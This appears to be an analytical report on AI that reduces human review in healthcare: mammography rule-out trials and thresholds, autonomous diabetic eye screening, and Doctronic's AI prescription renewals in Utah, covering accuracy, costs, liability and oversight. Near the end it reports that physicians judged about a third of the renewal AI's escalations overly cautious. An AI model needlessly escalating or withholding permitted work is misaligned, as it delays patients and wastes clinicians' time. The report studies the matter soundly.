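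Reading a tenth of scans twice and the rest once should have cut the trial's readings per woman from 2 to 1.1, or by 45%. The actual reduction was 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results of the trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 105,900 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (about 82 cases), and the double-reading group had 1.76 per 1,000 (about 93 cases).

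The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show only that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The estimate was 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that standard.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, not from having fewer interval cancers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers were only 0.2 per 1,000 lower with AI. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers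 to begin with, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have surfaced within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those women does them no good. Only later screening rounds can show how many there were of each.

The trial also changed both the number of readers and what those readers could see. It is good evidence for making the two changes together, but weaker evidence that a programme could drop the second reader without showing readers the AI's marks.

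### Scans that nobody reads

In the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues put the scans of 31,301 women through two procedures in parallel, which they describe in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). One was standard double reading. In the other, scans that the AI system Transpara rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

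The AI procedure needed 63.6% fewer readings than standard reading and found more cancers (7.3 per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3). But it also recalled 14.8% more women and failed the non-inferiority test for recalls.

Because the design was paired, two radiologists also read the scans that the AI procedure left unread. The AI procedure would have missed any cancer they found in those scans. A trial like MASAI can't identify these cancers, since each woman's scan goes through only one procedure and the trial compares group totals.

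*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article by ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara, reports that the AI procedure missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. The difference of 43 is larger than the gain of roughly 30 cancers that the published detection rates imply. The 11 may be all the cancers that the AI procedure missed, or only those in the unread scans. Either way, the unread scans should have held no more than 11 cancers that radiologists found.

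About 19,900 scans went unread and 11 known cancers were missed, so the selective error rate was at most 0.06%, or one known cancer in 1,800 scans. A random selection of the same size would have included about 125 of the cancers that standard reading found. Of the 11 missed cancers, 91% (presumably 10) had been spotted by only one of the two radiologists, so a single human reader would have missed about half of them too.

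Radiologists made about 39,800 readings of these scans to find at most 11 cancers, or one for every 3,600 readings. They can find many more by spending that time on other scans. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study in Scotland, where radiologists took another look at 1,345 scans that the AI had flagged and double reading had cleared. They found 11 cancers, one for every 122 scans.

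If the AI cleared a scan and both radiologists also missed the cancer in it, the paired comparison does not count the miss against either procedure. Such cancers appear only later, as interval cancers.

The extra recalls are harder to dismiss. There were about 7 more per 1,000 women, although roughly one recall in seven or eight led to a cancer diagnosis under both procedures. The increase came from ordinary digital mammography, where recalls rose by 13 per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both recalls and detections stayed about the same.

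By contrast, when Sossavi and colleagues pooled earlier studies of AI triage, recalls were 11% lower than with standard reading. Most of those studies were simulations that applied an AI to old scans and reused the decisions radiologists had already made. In Córdoba, radiologists made new decisions, with the AI's marks in view and most of the normal scans removed. The experiments with fact-checkers and clinicians give reason to expect people to behave differently in those conditions, though AITIC can't separate the effect of the marks from that of removing normal scans.

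### Readings saved and hours saved

Norwegian radiologists took a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41 to read a screening mammogram. Hovda and colleagues rounded this up to a minute to be safe, and estimated that reading all of Norway's screening mammograms in 2024 took 6.5 working years, or 9% of the time of the radiologists at the country's breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 4.5% of the radiologists' time.

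A recall takes a radiologist about an hour, as long as 60 readings. Dropping one reading for each of 1,000 women therefore saves enough time for fewer than 17 extra recalls. Hovda and colleagues calculated that if recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5% of women, radiologists would spend 4.6 more working years on recalls and save only 3.3 on reading.

The table applies these Norwegian times to the two trials. It leaves out consensus meetings, and for MASAI it uses the recall rates from an interim analysis, 2.15% with AI and 2.04% without.

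| Per 1,000 women | Readings saved | Extra recalls | Net time saved at 60 seconds a reading | Net time saved at 25 seconds a reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 884 | 1.1 | 13.6 hours | 5.0 hours |
| AITIC, all scans | 1,272 | 7 | 14.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| AITIC, digital mammography only | 1,242 | 13 | 7.7 hours | 4.4 hours lost |

AITIC saved over 40% more readings than MASAI but, on these assumptions, hardly any more time. The last column may be closer to the truth, because the scans an AI calls low-risk are probably among the quickest to read. Tomosynthesis scans take longer, so leaving those unread saves more time than the table suggests. Some of the extra recalls find cancers, so the hours spent on them aren't wasted. But a hospital short of radiologists would not get back 64% of their time by cutting readings by 64%.

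When AI replaces one of two independent readers, more disagreements need settling, because the AI and the remaining radiologist disagree more often than two radiologists do. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this with Google's mammography AI on about 116,000 past scans from the National Health Service (NHS). Ordinary readings fell by 46%, but readings to settle disagreements rose by 60%. They counted each reading to settle a disagreement as five ordinary readings, which put the overall reduction in workload at 32%.

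### Choosing a rule-out threshold

Every scheme of this kind needs a score below which a scan goes unread. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) examined how to choose this threshold in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, using 114,229 mammograms from one American centre. Of these, 864 were from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. An open-source model called Mirai gave each scan a risk score, and the researchers used the radiologists' actual decisions to work out what would have happened at different thresholds.

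They argue that the cancers radiologists would have missed anyway should be subtracted from the count of cancers among the unread scans. That count also doesn't account for the possibility that radiologists would do better on the remaining scans, which are fewer and contain a higher share of cancers. The table shows two of the thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans left unread | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
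| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Recalls avoided among women without cancer | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Extra missed cancers if radiologists catch 30% of those they had missed in the remaining scans | None | 121 |

At the lower threshold, the remaining scans include 129 cancers that radiologists had missed. Catching 30% of those would add about 39, which more than makes up for the 30 lost. But the 30% is an assumption, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the true figure is unknown. If radiologists caught only 10% of the missed cancers, screening at the lower threshold would detect about 17 fewer cancers overall, and if they caught none, it would detect 30 fewer.

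Compared with the lower threshold, the higher one saves radiologists another 44,093 readings, but the AI misses another 111 cancers that they had caught, one for every 400 scans. Among the first 41,127 scans, it missed one for every 1,400. The risk-coverage curve applies here too, and it gets steeper as the AI handles more scans.

The higher threshold is also optimal under Youden's J, a standard statistical method that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. This gives one per cent of the cancers the same weight as one per cent of the healthy scans. Because there were 131 healthy scans for every cancer, the method accepts one more unread cancer in exchange for sparing radiologists 131 normal scans, or about two hours of reading at a minute each. Avoided recalls add some benefit, but few programmes would choose that trade-off if asked directly. Under the cost rule, they have to state the trade-off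 as a figure.

Bernstein and colleagues meant their numbers to illustrate a method, and the numbers would differ with another AI. Mirai also analyzed only the 2D images, while the radiologists sometimes had tomosynthesis as well.

### When the scans change

A threshold chosen on old scans can perform poorly on new ones. Kelly and colleagues installed Google's AI at 12 NHS screening sites in London in 2023 and ran it on 9,266 women's scans without affecting their care. The researchers had set its thresholds using scans from around 2016. In the first weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

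The AI could still tell cancers from normal scans as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both the old scans and the new. But the scale of its scores had shifted, so a score that used to be unusual had become common. There was a hint of this problem in the older data, where the AI had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the older model. Kelly and colleagues raised the thresholds after about two weeks. Recall rates then fell to 6.7% and 10%, still well above the first reader's 4.7%.

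It was lucky that the scores drifted up, because excess recalls show up in the recall figures within days. If the scores had drifted down, a rule-out system would have left more scans unread, including some with cancers, and the screening service would have looked more efficient. The first firm evidence of harm would have been interval cancers a year or two later. A service can watch for a sudden change in the share of scans that go unread, but this share also varies from week to week as different women come in.

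Recalibration can also be difficult. In Scotland, the supplier advised de Vries and colleagues to recalibrate their AI before they started, but they had neither the time nor the approvals. They used thresholds from earlier scans at the same site, and the AI flagged 14.6% of scans, up from 13.0% before.

The AI couldn't read 10.4% of the examinations it received because they fell outside its permitted uses. An old software fault that logged staff out after 30 minutes also stopped the images of nearly 5,000 women from reaching it. A service has to keep enough radiologists to read all such scans in the usual way.

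### Where the money comes from

Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, modelled 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. In the model, one radiologist reads the 70% of scans with the lowest AI scores, and two read the rest. This saves €20,703 in reading costs over the women's lifetimes, but the AI licence costs €20,840.

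Readings are so cheap that removing some of them saves only about as much as the AI licence costs. At the Swedish hospital that supplied the prices, a reading costs €2.70, so removing 0.7 readings per scan saves €1.89, and the licence costs €1.90.

The model shows an overall saving of €59,320 and 10.8 extra years of healthy life across the 1,000 women, all from finding cancers earlier, when treatment costs less and works better. These gains now look optimistic because Lyth and colleagues assumed that every extra cancer found at screening meant one fewer interval cancer, which roughly halved the interval cancer rate in the model. MASAI's final results, published later, showed a 12% reduction, which could be due to chance.

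At the same prices, the AITIC approach would save €3.43 per woman in readings, but the licence would add €1.90 and the extra recalls, at €371 each, would add €2.60. Leaving two thirds of the scans unread would therefore cost about €1 more per woman than reading them all twice. It would also find one more cancer per 1,000 women, for around €1,100 before treatment costs. Many health services would consider that a bargain, but they would be paying for better detection, since the labour saving doesn't cover the licence and the extra recalls.

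A British model puts a much higher value on the labour saved. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, estimate that replacing one reader with AI saves £31 per woman over her lifetime and replacing both saves £160, while keeping both and adding AI costs £73 more. The health gains are tiny in every case, and for AI alone they are indistinguishable from zero, so these results depend mainly on the cost of reading. The model puts this at £25.11 per reading, around ten times the Swedish price. At the model's salary for a radiologist and the Norwegian study's working hours, that would pay for about 17 minutes. The figure allows for workload, locum staff and settling disagreements, but 17 minutes is still far longer than a 41-second reading, and the £160 saving is suspect until someone explains the gap.

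Neither calculation applies in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. There is no second reading for AI to replace, so AI that assists the radiologist is an added expense. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, an American modelling study, estimates that adding it to tomosynthesis costs $303,279 per year of healthy life gained. In 98% of the simulations, it wasn't cost-effective.

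### Who gets blamed for a missed cancer

When a radiologist wrongly overrules an AI, there is a record of the disagreement. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a test of how much this matters to potential jurors. Researchers at Brown and elsewhere had more than 1,300 members of the public read about a patient or family suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Neither case involved a mammogram, but the legal question, whether the radiologist met the duty of care, would be the same.

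The table shows the share of participants who sided against the radiologist, as reported in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
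| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

People judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had disagreed, although the scan and the mistake were the same. An AI that agreed made no clear difference to the verdict. Telling people how often the AI was wrong removed the added harshness in the brain case, but less than half of it in the lung case. Michael Bernstein, who led this study and the one on thresholds, suspects that people think of AI as magic until someone gives them its error rate.

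Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 people. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the brain scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan twice is therefore legally safer, but it uses up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

These were short written cases, without the expert witnesses or deliberation of a trial. But radiologists can respond to the incentive without being sued. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, argues that it discourages them from disagreeing with AI and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result. In screening, the easy way to avoid disagreeing is to recall the woman. An hour of recall work cancels out 60 readings, so even a little defensive practice could use up the savings in the earlier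 table.

Neither experiment included a scan that no radiologist had read. With such a scan, there is no radiologist to accuse of ignoring the AI, and the patient would have to make a claim against the hospital or the supplier. Some developers accept liability for their AI's decisions in diabetic eye screening.

### What women and regulators accept

*How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* (Popic, Marinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 40 Australian women of screening age. In late 2022 the women watched videos about screening and AI, then discussed four ways of using AI in small groups. They consistently rejected AI working alone. They disagreed most about triage, which the researchers described as AI clearing very low-risk scans without a radiologist reading them.

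Women who favoured triage liked saving radiologists for the difficult scans, and they tended to give weight to the evidence. For those against it, human control meant a person deciding on every mammogram, and evidence of safety didn't change their minds. Some called triage "sci-fi". A sample of forty women can show the range of opinion but not how common each view is, and these women were judging AI on what researchers knew in 2022. MASAI and AITIC may have reassured the supporters since then, but better trials probably won't persuade the opponents, because their objection was never about error rates.

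Some of the women suggested that radiologists check a sample of the scans that AI had cleared. This would help catch image problems and odd scores, but it would find few missed cancers. At the rate in AITIC, a radiologist would have to check more than 3,000 unread scans to find one cancer. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, want programmes to set up automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before leaving any scans unread.

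ScreenPoint Medical stated in March 2026 that neither Transpara's clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration nor its European certificate covers rule-out, and that doctors shouldn't manage patients on the basis of its analysis alone. The NHS programme requires two human readers. European guidelines recommend double reading, and Hovda and colleagues understand the EU's AI Act to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care. They think a European programme can currently replace at most one of the two radiologists with AI, though a looser definition of oversight might one day let AI clear low-risk scans alone.

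Some screening programmes have already dropped the second reader for some scans. De Vries and colleagues report that the programme in Denmark's capital region uses AI routinely and has cut its reading workload by a third and its recalls by a fifth. Linköping University Hospital in Sweden introduced Transpara in 2021 and keeps two readers for the 30% of scans with the highest scores. That is three times the share in MASAI, so the hospital saves less reading work but gets a second opinion on more of the doubtful scans.

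## Diabetic eye screening: a machine that diagnoses alone and refers the rest

Breast screening programmes still have at least one radiologist look at almost every scan. But since 2018, American clinics that screen for diabetic eye disease have been able to give patients a machine's diagnosis without any doctor looking at the images.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Treatment works best when it starts early, so guidelines recommend eye exams, usually every year. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the schedule, as Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) note in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

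Patients screened by an eye AI often would not have had an exam otherwise, whereas a radiologist would have read the mammograms that a mammography AI reads. In the cost rule, h (the share of cases people get wrong) therefore has to include patients who never reach a specialist. A machine that misses some disease can still find more of it than specialists do when half the patients don't visit them.

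### From photograph to result

Digital Diagnostics, a company in Iowa, makes LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to diagnose on its own.

At a primary-care clinic, a staff member takes two photographs of each of the patient's eyes, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The operators in the trial had never photographed eyes before and had four hours of training. An algorithm checks within seconds whether the images are clear and show the right area. If the images fail three times, the operator gives the patient drops to widen the pupils, waits up to half an hour and tries up to three more times. Once the images pass, a second algorithm looks for signs of disease, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into one result.

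The system has three possible outputs. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist, who examines the eyes before any treatment. If it finds mild retinopathy or none, the patient comes back in a year. These negatives are the accepted cases, because no person looks at the images. The third output is that the images are too poor for a diagnosis.

That last output is an abstention, and it becomes a deferral only if a person then examines the patient's eyes. Clinics at Johns Hopkins refer these patients just as they refer those who test positive, according to a 2026 abstract on a University of Wisconsin–Madison page. These patients have to make the same trip as those who test positive, but without a finding to justify it. Sending them home instead avoids the trip but leaves any disease undetected.

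### What the pivotal trial found

In 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary-care sites. Digital Diagnostics, then called IDx, funded the trial. Expert photographers also took wider images of each participant's eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded them to provide the reference standard.

The system found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% are corrected for the study's deliberate recruitment of extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. It gave a diagnosis to 96.1% of participants.

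The accuracy figures exclude the 33 people whose images weren't good enough, 10 of whom had the disease. If a clinic refers all 33, the uncorrected sensitivity rises from 87.4% to 88.0%, and specificity falls from 89.5% to 86.3%. If it refers none of them, sensitivity falls to 83.2%.

The table applies the published rates to 1,000 patients. About 19% of the participants recruited before or outside the search for high-risk patients had the disease, so 20% is a reasonable figure for people like them. The 10% column is for a healthier group.

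| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Images not good enough | 39 | 39 |
| Disease correctly detected | 84 | 167 |
| False positives | 80 | 72 |
| Total referrals | 203 | 278 |
| Disease missed | 12 | 25 |
| Correctly cleared | 785 | 697 |

At 20% prevalence, false positives and ungradable images add 111 referrals to the 167 correct ones. At 10%, they add 119 referrals to the 84 correct ones and make up most of the specialist's extra work. If all 1,000 patients went to a specialist instead, they would still need far more appointments.

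The selective error rate is 3.5% at the higher prevalence, nearly 60 times the 0.06% for unread mammograms in the Córdoba trial. But a missed case of retinopathy is generally less harmful than a missed cancer, because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and a patient who comes back next year can be screened again. The system also identified 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. It missed 3 of 19 cases of swelling at the centre of the retina that only a separate depth scan could reliably show.

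Specialists miss disease too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. But a specialist can notice other eye diseases during the visit. LumineticsCore tests only for retinopathy and related swelling, and it cleared 6 of the 11 participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

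### Do more patients get examined?

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) report the ACCESS trial in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. They randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre to receive either an AI exam on the spot or a referral to an eye specialist and education about why the exam mattered. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an exam, while 18 of the 82 in the referral group did so within six months.

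Of the 25 patients with a positive AI result, 16 (64%) went on to see a specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but that 22% is a share of all patients in the group. Of all 81 patients in the AI group, 16 (20%) saw a specialist, almost the same proportion, so the AI mainly changed which patients went. None of the 18 who went in the referral group had retinopathy. In the AI group, a retina specialist's review of the photographs implies that about 10 of the 25 positives were correct, so perhaps 6 of the 16 who went had the disease.

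Having the camera in the clinic contributed a lot to the full completion rate. A remote human reader could have graded the same photographs, but the AI gives a result immediately. A trial in Rwanda, summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, isolated the effect of that speed by randomly assigning 275 patients who needed referral to get their result either immediately or after human grading. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those told later, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

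### Do specialists get more done?

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial at an overcrowded eye clinic in Bangladesh that randomly assigned whole days to one of two procedures. On both kinds of day, eligible patients had the AI exam. On 51 days, those with a negative result could go home without seeing a specialist, while on the other 54 days everyone saw one. The three specialists didn't know which kind of day it was.

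The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour on AI days and 1.14 on other days, a 40% increase. Specialists saw about 1.12 of these patients an hour on both kinds of day, so the whole gain came from 331 patients whom the machine cleared without a specialist seeing them. The time saved in the fact-checking experiment also came from cases that people didn't review.

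The clinic could fill the freed places because it always had more patients waiting than it could treat. An American practice with fixed appointments might not be able to. The clinic also did not schedule more treatments for diabetic eye disease. It averaged 0.61 a day with AI and 0.70 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The payment code

American insurers pay for medical services by numbered codes. Code 92229, for retinal imaging with automated analysis, took effect in January 2021. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, normally prices a service from inputs such as staff time and equipment, but that method didn't capture the cost of the software. Medicare first left the price to regional contractors. Several paid $54.51, but the one covering Kentucky and Ohio set a lower price, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices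 new AI screening code*. In 2022, Medicare set a national rate of about $45 to $46, based on the price of another eye service, according to Bruce Document Blog (2026).

The rate has hardly changed since. Corcoran Consulting Group's *Ophthalmic Imaging CPT Codes and Payment Data* (2026) lists $46.76 for the AI exam, compared with $30.39 when a physician interprets the images remotely and $18.70 when other staff review them. Clinics generally can't bill more than one of these codes for the same patient on the same day. This makes it harder to pay a remote doctor to look at photographs the machine couldn't grade before the clinic sends the patient to a specialist.

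The clinic has to buy the camera and provide the operator, but some of the savings go to other people. In earlier work with young patients, Wolf and colleagues found that the AI exam saved money for patients and their carers. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026), a review, reports that economic models have also found AI screening cost-effective in several healthcare settings, but that these models lack real data on how many patients attend screening and follow-up. A referral can't save a patient's sight if the patient doesn't attend. The price of the exam can be uncertain too. A Canadian model of the cost per diagnosed case, described in AJMC (2026), used the American Medicare fee because Canada has no billing rate of its own.

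### Who answers for a missed diagnosis

The primary-care doctor who orders the exam doesn't read the images, so it would be odd to hold that doctor responsible for the reading. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review, says that the manufacturer takes on the liability by contract and calls this an exceptional arrangement. (Malpractice insurance, which covers a prescribing AI in Utah, is another way to provide for such claims.)

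The FDA authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. A clinic that used the system on a 15-year-old, as the ACCESS researchers did with consent, would be outside those conditions and probably couldn't rely on the developer's contractual promise to pay.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the country, wants developers to carry this risk. In a policy quoted in Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, it states that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability "arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis" and must accept it. That wording fits a false negative well, but it is a poorer fit when the system reports that the images are inadequate and the clinic never arranges another exam, because the machine has made no diagnosis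 and the failure looks like the clinic's.

In its later *AMA issues new principles*, the American Medical Association says it will press for limits on doctors' liability when they use AI. In June 2026 its delegates also voted to seek laws requiring AI tools to work at the treating physician's direction, and to study how regulators might license autonomous tools, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). These positions may be hard to combine, because doctors become easier to blame the more they direct the tool.

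Shifting liability to the developer also gives it a reason to prefer a system that refers too many people. A missed case could bring a lawsuit, while an unnecessary referral costs the developer almost nothing, even though it takes up a patient's day and a specialist's appointment.

### Use since 2018

Eight years after the authorisation, the published usage data end in June 2023, and they show very little use in a country where more than 30 million people have diagnosed diabetes. *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI devices through U.S. insurance claims* covers 11 billion claims dating back to January 2018. Only two uses of AI had passed 10,000 claims, the assessment of coronary artery disease and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy.

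Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, counted 14,133 AI services among 16 million privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023. One cardiac service accounted for 10,575 of them, leaving at most 3,558 for all others, including retinal exams.

Health records show a similar pattern. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that 3,440 patients in a network of 62 healthcare organisations had an AI eye exam from 2021 to 2023, or 0.09% of those with diabetes. The annual rate was flat, at 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. More than 80% of the patients who had the exam were in the South, so a few health systems may account for most of the use.

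Medicare claims for all AI services rose from 4,135 in 2018 to 157,956 in 2023, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. A billing code for AI analysis of heart traces was used for almost 40,000 patients in its first year, more than the retinal code was in three years, though a Mayo Clinic trial probably explains much of that.

### Why so few clinics use it

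Researchers who studied EyeArt, a rival system, blame the modest fee, the cost of cameras and the work of connecting the system to a clinic's computers (Eyes On Eyecare, 2025). Figures from the University of California's retinal screening programme, in which people read the images, partly support this explanation. In 2022, the programme examined 7,450 patients at 20 sites, or about 370 a site. At today's Medicare rate for the AI exam, that volume would bring each site around $17,400 a year to pay for the camera, operator and software. All four campuses were unsure their programmes could pay for themselves, according to *Implementation Mapping of the Collaborative University of California Teleophthalmology Initiative (CUTI)*.

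But low payment can't be the whole explanation. Remote imaging with human readers also needs a camera and an operator, and it pays less per exam. Yet in the records Hutton describes, its use rose by 185% from 2021 to 2023 while use of the AI exam stayed flat. Something specific to the AI exam must have held it back. The most likely causes are the software's price and the work of installing it, though none of these usage studies tested them.

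The final rate of ungradable images was 4% in the pivotal trial, 2% to 5% in Bangladesh and zero in ACCESS, but keeping it that low takes work. Nearly a quarter of the pivotal trial's participants needed dilating drops before the system could give a diagnosis, and a wait of up to half an hour is hard to fit into a routine appointment. A clinic that skipped the drops would have to refer about a quarter of its patients for poor images alone, which would remove much of the reason for having the machine. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the developer's later test of a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye, which might reduce both the expense and the work.

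Missed referrals harm patients but probably do little to discourage clinics from using the AI exam. The clinic can bill for the exam whether or not the patient sees a specialist, and a national quality measure for health plans also counts it as a completed eye exam, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Attendance can be far below the 64% in ACCESS. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reports that in a Stanford programme that combined the system with human graders, 99 of 279 patients (35.5%) attended follow-up within three months.

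Of the 200 patients with disease in the table's 20% column, the system would refer about 175, including 8 with ungradable images. If 64% of those referred attended, 112 would see a specialist and 63 would not, more than twice the 25 whose disease the machine missed. Raising attendance to 80% would get another 28 patients to a specialist, compared with another 16 for an algorithm that missed nothing.

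## Prescription renewals in Utah: an AI that must know when to call a doctor

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions in Utah for $4 each. If the AI doesn't clear a request, the patient can have a free video visit with a physician, Medical Economics (2026) reports. This makes a doctor much easier to reach than in eye screening, where many of the patients an AI refers never see a specialist. The AI has to call a doctor often enough to keep patients safe, but not so often that the visits cost more than the service earns.

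A renewal continues a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. State and federal laws let only licensed professionals authorise a renewal, but since 2024 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to waive state rules temporarily so that companies can test AI products. The Office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed such a waiver in October 2025, and Doctronic's service opened in January 2026. The Office's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which is the signed text despite its title, sets out the terms.

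### From request to pharmacy

The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the request goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request (the pilot's word for deferral) to a doctor licensed in Utah.

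The AI must escalate a case to a doctor when it falls outside the guidelines or is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal. But if the software can't match the patient to the prescription, it declines the renewal and gives the patient a technical-support address instead of deferring to a doctor.

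The agreement lists 192 drugs, ranging from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, diabetes tablets and blood thinners. The AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

Doctors check less of the AI's work as the pilot proceeds:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
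| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the event |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

Two published accounts of these phases differ from the agreement, which counts patients across all drugs and has doctors check every phase-two decision. Medical Economics describes 250 decisions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes doctors checking only 10% of cases in phase two. Counting by class would be much stricter, because the agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes and doctors could have to check 2,250 decisions in advance. The Office's director can amend the protocol in writing, so the state may have adopted counting by class later.

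To finish phase one, the AI must show consistent safety as well as reach 250 patients, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. Because a doctor checked every decision, the pilot's coverage was still zero.

### What the doctors made of the AI's decisions

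In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. The table converts these rates into numbers of cases, assuming the 69% applies to all escalations.

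| Per 100 requests | AI recommended renewal | AI escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Physician agreed | 65.5 | 19.3 |
| Physician disagreed | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Total | 72 | 28 |

About 8.7% of all requests therefore went to a doctor needlessly. In another 6.5%, the AI recommended a renewal when the physician wanted more information first.

Zach Boyd, who heads the Office, has called the AI overly cautious, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But for every four requests that the AI escalated needlessly, there were three that it was ready to renew before the physician was. Moving the threshold for escalation would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. To reduce both, Doctronic needs an AI that sorts requests better or has more information about them.

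Doctronic also cites 97% agreement with doctors, which comes from the same data but uses a more generous definition. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and it counted as agreement if either found the renewal appropriate. The second physician agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases, which raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%.

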